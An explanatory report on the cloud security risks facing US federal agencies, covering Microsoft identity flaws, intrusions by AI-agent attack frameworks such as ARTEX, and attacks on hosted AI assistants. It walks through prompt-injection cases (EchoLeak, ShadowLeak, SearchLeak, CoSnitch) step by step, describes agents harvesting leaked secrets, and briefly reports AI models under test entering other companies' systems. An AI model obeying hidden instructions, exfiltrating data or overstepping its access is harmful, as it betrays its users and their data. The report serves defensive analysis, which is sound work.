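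Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. In August it also stopped customers' tenants from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said little more than that in its brief public notice in September. SecurityWeek objected that the notice disguised how serious the flaw had been. Microsoft has been removing such tokens from its systems, but Mollema complained that it had not disclosed how many of its services still used them.

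### SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves

In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, to break into servers running it. Organisations can install SharePoint on their own machines or rent a hosted version, SharePoint Online. The flaws affected only the installed version, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).

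Microsoft found that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 7 July, and it named two Chinese state groups among them. One of these, Linen Typhoon, has long targeted organisations linked to government and defence. A third group, also apparently based in China, began using the flaws on 18 July to install ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays.

The attackers also stole the secret "machine keys" that a SharePoint server uses to confirm that data sent back to it is genuine. An intruder who has copied these keys may be able to return after the owner has repaired the flaw, so owners had to install the update, replace the keys and restart the server. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told owners who couldn't turn on a particular scanning feature to disconnect their public-facing servers until a remedy was available.

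Microsoft repaired the Entra flaw for everyone in three days, and the contrast with SharePoint supports the argument that shared platforms get repairs sooner. It doesn't show that hosted software has fewer serious flaws, since the Entra flaw existed only in the hosted service. The SharePoint owners ran separate servers with the same defects, so they shared the kind of risk that critics of the Windows monoculture had described.

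### Which failures came from sharing

An agency that runs its own email could make most of the same initial mistakes, such as forgetting a test account, keeping a key for seven years or connecting an infected laptop. Attackers can also steal its keys, as they did from organisations that ran their own SharePoint servers. But a stolen machine key puts one organisation's SharePoint system at risk, whereas the stolen Microsoft key worked on the mailboxes of every Exchange Online customer.

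The Entra flaw came from sharing, since a system with a single customer can't confuse that customer with another. The mix-up between consumer and business keys also arose because one provider served both groups and gave them a common list of keys. Sharing may also help explain why the 2016 key was still in use. Replacing a key by hand risked an outage for many customers at once, so Microsoft had a strong reason to stop doing it after one replacement went badly.

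The Midnight Blizzard case involved both a risk common to all suppliers and one created by concentration. Any supplier's mailboxes contain emails from its customers, and a break-in at a small software firm would expose those too. But because so many agencies shared one supplier, a single break-in exposed emails from many agencies, and all of them had to look for stolen passwords in the same month.

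How far a failure spreads also depends on the shared platform's design. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended separate keys for each customer, which would have limited a thief with one key to one customer's data. Government clouds with their own keys apply the same idea to a group of customers. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has made stronger isolation a company-wide priority since 2023. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the objectives in its security programme had reached their targets and another three were close. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so much of the work probably remains.

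These cases give only a rough idea of how often a platform fails, which was the most important number in the earlier example of fifty agencies. If Storm-0558 was the only exploited failure of that scale at the three big providers in ten years, the rate is one in thirty provider-years, or about 3 percent a year. That is also the rate at which the hypothetical platform in the example stopped being safer than separate systems. But a single event is consistent with almost any rate between 0.1 percent and nearly 20 percent, and the count leaves out undetected intrusions.

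## How do attackers who use AI agents reach agencies through the cloud?

In the best-documented cloud intrusions of autumn 2026, attackers who used AI agents logged in to tenants with programs' credentials that they had stolen or found in public code, so they didn't need a flaw in the cloud platform. The agents let them try many tenants at once and take control of some within hours.

### What an agentic offensive framework does

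An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents carry out the stages of a computer intrusion with little human direction. The best known, ARTEX, is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation has people break into its systems to find weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents plan the steps, run the programs they need, read the results and decide what to try next.

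Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, that the ARTEX framework works with any AI model and builds a map of the machines and weaknesses it finds. If one developer blocks attackers from using its model, they can connect ARTEX to another developer's.

Defenders and attackers have shared tools for years. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) cites two older testing programs, Metasploit and Burp Suite, and argues that ARTEX adds the judgment attackers used to supply. GitGuardian, which sponsored the article, sells protection against leaked passwords and so benefits if the threat looks serious. But the FBI has similarly warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

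ARTEX appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a free release earlier in 2026. In October its developer, a Chinese security engineer, said that criminals had misused a tool meant for learning and authorised testing, and that there would be no more public versions. This didn't remove the copies people already had. GitGuardian has since counted roughly 45 attack frameworks of this kind, including copies and variants. One of them, AntiFox, derives from ARTEX, and researchers have linked it to similar activity on AWS.

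### Who has used ARTEX and Cairn

The earliest reports concerned banks. In October the security company CrowdStrike described a China-based attacker who had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial organisations, and reports of attacks in Japan followed. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had abused the tool, including two that Microsoft classes as Chinese, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, and two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Criminals have also started using ARTEX.

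Cairn is a separate framework with fewer publicly known users. Greig (2026) collects the reports about it in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Amazon said Chinese hackers had used it to break into several Asian universities, and apparently to discover a previously unknown flaw. Google saw it used in intrusions at American aerospace companies and described it as good at getting from a single network address to the attacker's final goal.

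### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise application identities

The most detailed case so far involves Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been stealing data since 2021. Microsoft blamed the group for a break-in at ConnectWise in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). ConnectWise's software helps outside IT firms run their customers' computers, and those customers are often too small to have much IT staff.

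The campaign began by September 2026 and targeted hundreds of organisations around the world, including some in government, the military and the defence industry. As part of it, Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organisations from 11 to 14 October. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones. Nearly 98 percent of the responses were lockouts, so most of the attempts were on accounts that were already locked.

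They did much better with application identities, the accounts that belong to programs. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which copies customers' email and files, needs standing permission to enter each customer's tenant. Suppose the benefits agency hires a small IT firm, which connects Cloud Backup to the agency's tenant. An administrator approves the connection once. After that, the backup program logs in every night with its own credentials, and no person confirms the login on a phone.

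The attack through ConnectWise then went roughly as follows:

1. Storm-0940 gained control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October.
2. AI agents used the stolen credentials to try to enter more than 2,250 customer tenants. Where a customer had approved the application, the tenant could accept the login as genuine.
3. In some tenants the agents looked through the directory of users and permissions, then changed accounts, groups and administrator roles.
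4. They also added new credentials to applications, which gave them another way in.
5. On 17 October ConnectWise found the unauthorised access and shut down Cloud Backup and two related services. It began restoring them in stages a few days later.

The new credentials make this sort of intrusion hard to end. If the benefits agency disconnected the backup tool on Saturday, an intruder who had already added a credential to the payment program's identity could return on Sunday as the payment program. Microsoft warned that such changes can keep working after the original application is safe again, and ConnectWise told customers to check their own tenants for them. Responsibility for limiting the backup tool's powers depends on how the provider, supplier and customer divide their duties.

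According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), Storm-0940 failed against most of the organisations it targeted. But Microsoft also said the group had gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations". In several cases, it gained this access within three hours of first targeting the organisation.

Nobody has published the number of tenants that Storm-0940 entered through ConnectWise. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw login attempts from the attackers' addresses at more than 1,000 tenants, and that attempts seemed to succeed at over 300 of them. That figure overstates the number of victims, because some of the 300 did not have the ConnectWise application and the logins there gave access to nothing. Even a login that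 gave access doesn't prove theft. Greig includes government among the sectors that Storm-0940 breached, but none of these reports identifies a US agency that the group entered through ConnectWise.

The figure of 2,900 login attempts a minute describes a burst, and perhaps only the part of the campaign that didn't work. Kapko gives it as the peak of the failed password guessing at eight organisations, but also quotes Microsoft using it for the 2,250 tenants. At that rate, the agents could have tried every tenant once in about 47 seconds. But the password guessing lasted four days and averaged only about 26 attempts a minute.

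Microsoft said the campaign did not exploit a vulnerability in its systems. If so, the ConnectWise case differs from the Storm-0558 and Entra cases, where Microsoft's own identity checks failed. The shared platform still widened the attackers' reach, because thousands of organisations had connected the same backup tool to the same identity service.

### Secrets left in public code

Attackers can use credentials that somebody has already published instead of breaking into a supplier. Programmers often write the secret a program uses to log in into its code while testing and forget to remove it. If a contractor for the benefits agency puts the code of a claims form on GitHub with the secret still in it, anyone who finds it can log in as that program. Deleting the line later doesn't necessarily help, since GitHub keeps earlier versions of the file.

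Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to look for such mistakes. From 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw logins to various tenants from a single internet address, using stolen program credentials that were still valid.

In one case the agent searched GitHub, found a working secret and logged in to Entra as the program the secret belonged to. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, the service where customers store passwords and encryption keys. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, the agent corrected the version without human help and was getting data again about 28 seconds later.

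A breach of a key vault is particularly damaging because the vault's contents open other systems. The benefits agency might keep the password to its medical records there, so an intruder using the identity of a minor web form could gain access to two million people's files. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that attackers also took data from storage accounts and abused Azure's AI services.

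Attackers can use stolen application identities to destroy data as well as expose it. In September, a month before the ConnectWise attack, *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) described agent-driven attacks on Azure customers by another group. Over 18 hours, the intruders deleted most of the storage accounts they had targeted, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). This could be worse than theft for an agency that pays benefits, because the agency might continue paying people after a leak but can't calculate payments from records that no longer exist.

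GitGuardian tested how much specialised tooling an agent needs for this kind of search. It planted nine credentials in a simulated code collection, some of them in old versions of files, and had a copy of ARTEX search it without a secrets scanner. The agent's general abilities were enough. This was a vendor's test on material it had planted, so it provides little evidence of how often real agencies leave secrets in public code.

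### What governments have confirmed

The strongest official statement about US agencies is brief and comes from CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November. The alert says CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at operators of critical infrastructure. It names five frameworks, including ARTEX and Cairn. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected.

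The alert doesn't say how many of these intrusions went through a cloud. Its advice covers both cloud routes, such as exposed secrets and application identities with more access than they need, and ordinary ones, such as unpatched equipment connected to the internet. Canada's cyber security centre gave more specific evidence, saying it had dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to cloud systems in less than three hours.

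The FBI gave the same figure for some ARTEX intrusions in a November alert. It followed the alert on 1 December with a six-step programme called Countershift. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the programme as an effort to strengthen resilience and keep essential services running. The FBI's director said Countershift should also get reports of possible intrusions to investigators faster.

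Microsoft, the FBI and Canada all give the three-hour figure, but they may partly be describing the same intrusions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. All three also apply the figure to selected cases, and none gives an average that includes the targets where attackers took days or never got in.

Many federal bodies disclosed breaches that autumn. Greig names nine, and the coverage that the article links to gives some idea of what happened at most of them:

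| Body | What it disclosed | Link to a cloud platform or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Exposure of sensitive data on 3 million people | Neither |
| Treasury Department | Systems taken offline at its financial crimes unit | Neither |
| Transportation Department | A cyberattack | Neither |
| Justice Department | An attack on its firearms bureau, with ransomware | Neither |
| Agriculture Department | A breach that led staff to take systems offline | Neither |
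| CIA | A breach of an unclassified intelligence system | Neither |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The same system | Neither |
| US Courts | An attack and outage at bankruptcy courts | Neither |
| FBI | A data breach | Neither |

"Neither" means that Greig's article does not report that the attackers came through the cloud or used AI in that breach. Some of these cases may well be among CISA's "numerous incidents", but the Defense Department and the courts are outside the civilian executive branch, so CISA's statement about that branch can't refer to them. The cluster of breaches is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it because agencies had breaches before ARTEX existed, and news of one wave of attacks prompts people to look harder for intruders who may have been there for some time.

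In the same weeks, the European Commission confirmed an attack that used AI, and Canada and Ghana disclosed incidents on 30 November. Firms that investigate breaches told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Those firms see only the victims who call them, but the increase fits what CISA describes.

### How much of this is new

CISA says that agentic frameworks have changed the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but not the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they look for. Britain's cyber security centre titled its own alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster".

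Storm-0940's history supports the claim about methods. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) described the group getting in with guessed passwords that other attackers had collected through a network of hijacked devices. The group has also long added credentials to existing applications. Midnight Blizzard combined a guessed password with a forgotten application to reach Microsoft's own email in 2023.

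The evidence on speed is more mixed, because attackers can guess passwords quickly without AI. In June 2026, Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* recorded more than 81 million automated login attempts against its customers over fifteen days. That averages about 3,750 a minute, faster than Storm-0940's peak. Huntress did not attribute the attack to an AI framework. The attackers got into at least 78 accounts, roughly one for every million attempts.

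It is also hard to tell from login records whether an AI agent or an ordinary script is at work. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress found its own data on the ConnectWise attack consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but described the activity as a human operator steering scripted tools. A script with the same stolen credentials could have tried 2,250 tenants about as fast as the agents did. The attack's reach came mainly from the permissions customers had given the backup tool.

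AI probably made more difference after the attackers logged in. Each tenant has its own users, permissions and stored data, so an attacker has to work out what is valuable and how to get more access. Agents can do that in many tenants at once, at any hour. The 28-second correction in the GitHub case is a small example of this work, though a careful programmer could have written a script to try the other version automatically.

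Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a recent change in how attackers use AI. Google had reported in September that the more advanced groups were starting to move from asking a model for help with single tasks to using agents to carry out a series of tasks. By the end of October, Google was publishing advice on intrusions at "machine speed".

Microsoft's three-hour figure doesn't show that AI made Storm-0940 faster, because it comes without a figure for how long the same group took to gain privileged access in, say, 2024. It seems likely that AI shortened the time, given how many separate organisations now say so, but by how much is unclear. The lower need for skill may matter more than the speed, because AI saves an already skilled group some hours but lets less skilled people carry out attacks they could not have managed before.

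### What three hours means for a daily review

Suppose the benefits agency has a small security team that checks its alerts every morning at nine. An intruder starts at a random time and controls the tenant three hours later. Assume, generously, that the first suspicious login raises an alert at once and that the team recognises it as soon as they see it.

The team catches the intruder in time only if nine o'clock falls within those three hours, a chance of 3 in 24, or one in eight. Otherwise, the intruder already has control by the time anyone looks. Averaged over all cases, the intruder has control for about nine hours before the morning check.

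| When staff check alerts | Chance of a check within three hours | Longest time the intruder has control before a check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on weekdays | 9% | 69 hours |
| 9 a.m. every day | 12.5% | 21 hours |
| Every eight hours | 37.5% | 5 hours |
| Every three hours | 100% | none |

The team that checks only on weekdays is in the worst position. It won't see an intrusion that begins just after Friday's check until Monday, and an attacker who plans ahead will choose Friday. Even checking every three hours leaves no time to investigate. If the team needs an hour to understand an alert and cut off the account, it has to check every two hours, day and night, which small agencies usually can't staff.

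The same morning routine would give the team three chances to catch an intruder who needs three days. Faster attacks can therefore make a procedure that worked tolerably well nearly useless, even if the attackers' methods are old and the agency changes nothing. ConnectWise took about two days to get from the first suspicious activity to finding the misused identities, long enough for sixteen three-hour intrusions in a row.

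The attack in the GitHub case was too fast for human review. An hourly check would fall within a given five minutes only one time in twelve. The agency would have even less than five minutes, because that time includes the agent's search of a public website, which the agency can't see, and only the login and what followed happened in the victim's tenant.

Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, notes that fast attackers trade stealth for speed, and a program can easily spot thousands of failed logins in a minute. CISA therefore tells agencies to watch for bursts of activity. It also wants them to decide in advance who may cut off an account during an attack, and to test those steps. A stolen credential that works the first time is much harder to spot, but a backup tool that logs in from an unfamiliar address and starts changing administrator roles is still unusual enough to trigger an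 automatic block.

Automatic blocks are sometimes wrong. If the backup tool were wrongly cut off, the benefits agency would lose one night's copies, but wrongly cutting off the payment program could stop that month's payments. An agency would therefore want to decide for each program, well before an attack, whether to allow automatic blocks, and many agencies have hundreds of programs.

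## What new exposures come from the AI models hosted on the same cloud?

The biggest new exposure from a hosted AI model is that text written by a stranger can change what software does with an employee's access. Using the model also creates more copies of agency data, such as records of staff questions and the model's answers. In addition, the company stores the model's weights, which foreign states have good reason to steal, on its systems alongside government files.

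### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a claims officer at the benefits agency asks an AI assistant to summarise an applicant's medical file. The assistant finds related documents, adds them to the question and sends everything to a model on the provider's servers. The model may first request a tool, such as a search of the payments database, and then it returns a summary. Data could leak or change at each point:

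| Point | How data could leak | How someone could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Application | An intruder with the officer's login token asks questions as the officer | An intruder rewrites the standing instructions that go with every question |
| Retrieved documents | The search picks up files that the officer should not have been able to open | An applicant hides instructions in a medical report |
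| Model service | A flaw in the software that runs the model exposes one customer's data to another | An intruder changes the model or its settings |
| Hardware | Someone who controls the machine reads its memory | The same person changes the memory |
| Connected tools | The model's output makes a tool send records outside | The output makes a tool change bank details |
| Logs | Someone reads the stored questions, files and answers | An intruder deletes the traces of an attack |
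| Answer on screen | The screen loads an image from a web address that contains stolen data | A false summary leads to a wrong decision |

Several of these risks are familiar from ordinary cloud software. A stolen token gives access to an AI assistant much as it does to email, and the NVIDIA flaw of July 2025 was in the layer that runs models. Logs are a less obvious risk. If the provider records whole requests, a medical file included in one is stored in a second place, where different people may be able to read it. The agency then depends on its contract and the government's data-separation rules for AI services to protect that copy.

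The retrieved documents are the least familiar risk, because an attacker can use them without logging in to anything.

### EchoLeak and prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that it acts against its user's wishes. The best-documented case in office software is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how researchers at Aim Security could take data from an organisation by sending one email:

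1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business, and its instructions seem to address a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and picks up the attacker's email along with confidential material.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Copilot writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter, for outside links, misses it.
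4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the screen is set to trust, and the attacker receives the address with the data in it.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email also contains an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would see at most what looks like a broken image.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The fix took four months, much longer than the three days for the Entra flaw, though EchoLeak involved several separate safeguards.

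Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection that took data from an AI product in real use. But *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

Researchers have since found more flaws of this kind:

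- ShadowLeak (2025) affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect private messages and send them out. OpenAI fixed it about two months after the report.
- SearchLeak (June 2026) needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which The Next Web notes that anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag. The link carried instructions that Copilot's search then followed. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could have obtained emails, files and the security codes that people use as a second login step. Microsoft has fixed it.
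- CoSnitch (August 2026) could plant false instructions in Copilot's memory, which carries over from one conversation to the next. UNU, the United Nations University, explains that the instructions survived password changes and could make Copilot describe real security warnings as harmless. The fix came eight months after the report. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* says that Microsoft again made it on its own servers.
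- ReLeak is the name for three methods against Copilot that need no click, which Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported on 5 December.

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no publicly known victims, but this is only partly reassuring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's own monitoring might have recorded nothing in the ShadowLeak case, because the data left from OpenAI's servers. An agency attacked this way would learn of the theft only if the provider noticed it.

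### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for, say, a surname, and a badly written website runs the command. Programmers prevent this by marking whatever the visitor types as data, so the database never treats it as a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this remedy doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates the officer's question from the applicant's medical report. The NCSC therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely.

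Developers can still make these attacks harder. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling text from outside the organisation, filtering it before the model reads it, restricting which addresses an answer can load images from, and limiting what the assistant can retrieve when outside text is present. But an assistant that ignores outside email is less useful, since much of office work consists of answering it. Labels help only as far as the model treats the labelled text as information rather than instructions, and these attacks work because models don't always do so.

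Limiting the damage is probably more dependable than trying to recognise every attack. Willison calls the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The benefits agency needs the first two, because its job is to read what strangers send it about their health. It can remove the third by running the summarising model with no internet access and showing its answers as plain text.

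That would stop the leak, but an applicant could still hide an instruction in a medical report for the model to describe the evidence as conclusive. The false summary would go to the claims officer without any data leaving the agency. The agency therefore needs staff to check some summaries against the original files, which takes up part of the time the model was meant to save.

### What an agent can do with an employee's permissions

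Most employees can open far more files than they read. Suppose the claims officer has access to 40,000 files and opens 30 a day. Someone who watched the officer's screen for a working week would see 150. An assistant with the officer's permissions can search all 40,000 in one request, and an instruction hidden in an email can make it do so. Varonis describes the result as the attacker inheriting the victim's access without logging in.

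An AI agent can also take actions. If the officer's agent can update records, a hidden instruction could make it change the bank details on a payment. The agency's logs would show an ordinary change by an authorised user, much as they would have after an attack through the Entra flaw.

Shared agents can also expose their creators' files. A manager might build an agent to answer questions about overdue claims, connect it to their own files and share it with forty colleagues. If it runs with the manager's permissions, anyone who can get text to it may be able to reach those files. If the manager then changes jobs and nobody turns the agent off, it resembles the forgotten test application that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft's email.

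Agents can also cause harm without an attacker's instructions. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that AI models under test entered other companies' systems in 2026, including parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### How many agents the government runs

The best public figures come from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models to service members, civilian staff and contractors. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a Google tool on the platform that lets all 3 million of these people build agents without writing code. The agents can perform multistep tasks, take in various data sources and be shared with whole teams "for immediate deployment".

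An official told Breaking Defense (2026) in April that staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and had used them in 1.1 million sessions, each of which is one person using one agent once. In June the department's Chief Digital and AI Office put the number of agents at "hundreds of thousands" (CDAO, 2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives more than half a million, which fits the official trend, but Google sponsored the page and sells the tool.

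These counts overstate how many agents do regular work. The April figures average about eleven sessions per agent, and a popular agent may account for thousands of them, so many of the others were probably experiments. An abandoned agent can still be a risk if it stays connected to data. Comparable counts for civilian agencies are hard to find.

By September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them more or less daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks. Data has fewer ways to leave those networks, so it is harder to steal through prompt injection. But intelligence analysts often work with text that adversaries wrote, and hidden instructions in that text could still distort a model's summary.

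One common safeguard is to have a person approve an agent's actions. In April, staff ran about 180,000 agent sessions a week on GenAI.mil. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the department would need 6,000 hours of review a week, or 150 full-time reviewers. An Agriculture Department technology official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Agencies could require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to outsiders. Searches would then go unreviewed, though, and EchoLeak needed only a search and an image.

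### Theft of model weights

A state that copied a frontier model's weights would get the model without paying for its very expensive training. It could also remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer monitoring its use. According to the Atlantic Council brief, private training data, research methods and the settings developers use to adapt their models also lie near the weights. The brief also warns that organisations short of AI chips may accept weaker security to get them sooner, and that some newer AI-focused cloud companies lack the mature security teams of the three largest cloud providers.

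The most widely used scale for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to steal them and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
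| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An attacker at level 5 might have a thousand skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND thought that defending against such an attacker would take years of further investment. Its proposals include keeping fewer copies of the weights, narrowing the ways software can access them and planning for dishonest staff.

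Hosting makes the first of these proposals harder to carry out, because a provider that serves a model in commercial, government and classified regions needs copies in each and must guard them all.

It is less clear whether hosting model weights puts agency data on the same cloud at greater risk. Weights give states one more reason to attack a cloud provider, but states already do so for other reasons. Investigators did not report that Storm-0558 or Midnight Blizzard was after weights when they attacked Microsoft. The added risk depends mostly on which systems and staff the weights and the agency data share. If the same administrators and control plane serve both, an intruder looking for weights could also steal medical records. The agency's extra risk is probably small if the provider keeps the weights in a separate system with its own logins.

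Protections built for model weights don't necessarily protect the agency's data either. Weights are big files, so a provider can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabits a second, copying them would take about nine days, which gives the provider time to notice. Storm-0558 took 60,000 emails from the State Department. If they averaged 100 kilobytes each (an invented size), they would total about six gigabytes, and copying them at the same speed would take 80 minutes.

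Stolen weights could also harm an agency indirectly. An attacker with a copy of the model behind the agency's assistant could test thousands of hidden instructions on it without the provider seeing, then send the assistant only the one that worked best.

### Confidential computing

Cloud providers normally encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to work on readable data. Someone who controls the server may therefore be able to read a medical file or a model's weights from memory during processing. Confidential computing hardware prevents most of this exposure. The processor keeps the data in memory encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip, and decrypts it only inside itself.

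The customer also needs to know that the remote machine has this protection. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and which software it is running. The benefits agency's program can check it and send the medical file only if the attestation is valid. As with login tokens, the check depends on a signing key, which here is inside the chip.

In 2025 several groups of researchers broke this protection with cheap equipment. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM, a $50 device that sits between the processor and an older type of memory and defeats protections from Intel and AMD. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere presented TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory and costs under $1,000. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way each time, so someone who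 records the traffic can look for repeats and work out secrets. The TEE.fail team recovered attestation keys this way, and also used forged attestations to get around NVIDIA's protection for AI chips.

All these attacks require physical access to the server, so intruders who work over the internet, such as Storm-0940, can't carry them out. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features. Confidential computing still helps protect the benefits agency against a stolen administrator account, but it helps less against a technician in the data centre or a state that can tamper with equipment on its way there.

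Stolen attestation keys weaken even that distinction. An attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and use the key to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attacker would still have to divert the agency's data to that machine, which is a serious obstacle. The agency could make the attack harder by accepting only chips that the provider has registered in its own buildings, but this would again require trusting the provider, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary.

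None of this hardware helps against prompt injection either, because a model running in encrypted memory still processes an attacker's email the same way.

### When one company stores the data, hosts the model and sells the defence

In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft ran the mailbox that received the email, the assistant that read it, the filters that missed it and the trusted service that would have relayed the stolen data. Afterwards, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity and was the source for the statement that nobody had exploited it. It also sells security products to many of the same customers. Google and AWS likewise combine storage, hosted models and security tools. Because developers restrict their most powerful models, a cloud provider may have some say in which defenders can use them.

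An agency that buys everything from one company has little independent evidence when something goes wrong. The Atlantic Council brief says providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without customers' help, and criticises letting them choose which flaws to publish. A provider can also earn money by selling defences against weaknesses in its own products, which gives it mixed incentives. The State Department could detect the Storm-0558 intrusion only because it paid for the more expensive licence. An intruder who reaches the control plane may also be able to switch off the security tools.

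EchoLeak also provides evidence in favor of having one company run both the cloud and the AI assistant. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, despite having an interest in playing it down. Microsoft could also fix the mailbox, the assistant and the filters together for every customer. If three companies had run them, each would have had to make its own changes, and an agency might have spent weeks finding out which was at fault. Duties are simpler to divide between provider, model developer and agency when the first two are the same firm.

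Integration can also reduce the number of outside companies with access to an agency's systems. A separate security company that monitors an agency's email needs standing permission to enter the agency's tenant, the kind of access that Storm-0940 exploited through ConnectWise in October 2026. A built-in tool doesn't need another company's login, and it can use records from inside the platform that outsiders never see. Microsoft searched such records and found 21 of the organisations that Storm-0558 had broken into.

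For a small agency with few security staff, these advantages probably outweigh the conflict of interest. A larger agency can afford to keep some evidence outside the provider's control, for example by continuously copying its login and AI records to storage that the provider's administrators can't change. This costs money and creates another store of sensitive data to protect. It also wouldn't have caught an attack like ShadowLeak, in which the provider might have held the only record of the theft.

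## What must a provider prove before agencies may use its cloud?

A provider must describe how it secures its service, have an independent assessor check the description, and keep supplying evidence afterwards. FedRAMP reviews this material once for the whole government, and each agency then decides whether the service is safe enough for its own use. Most of what providers must prove concerns ordinary cloud security, and very little concerns AI models.

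### Who answers for the risk

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the head of the benefits agency is responsible for the security of the agency's systems, including the parts it rents. Before a system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorization accepting its remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

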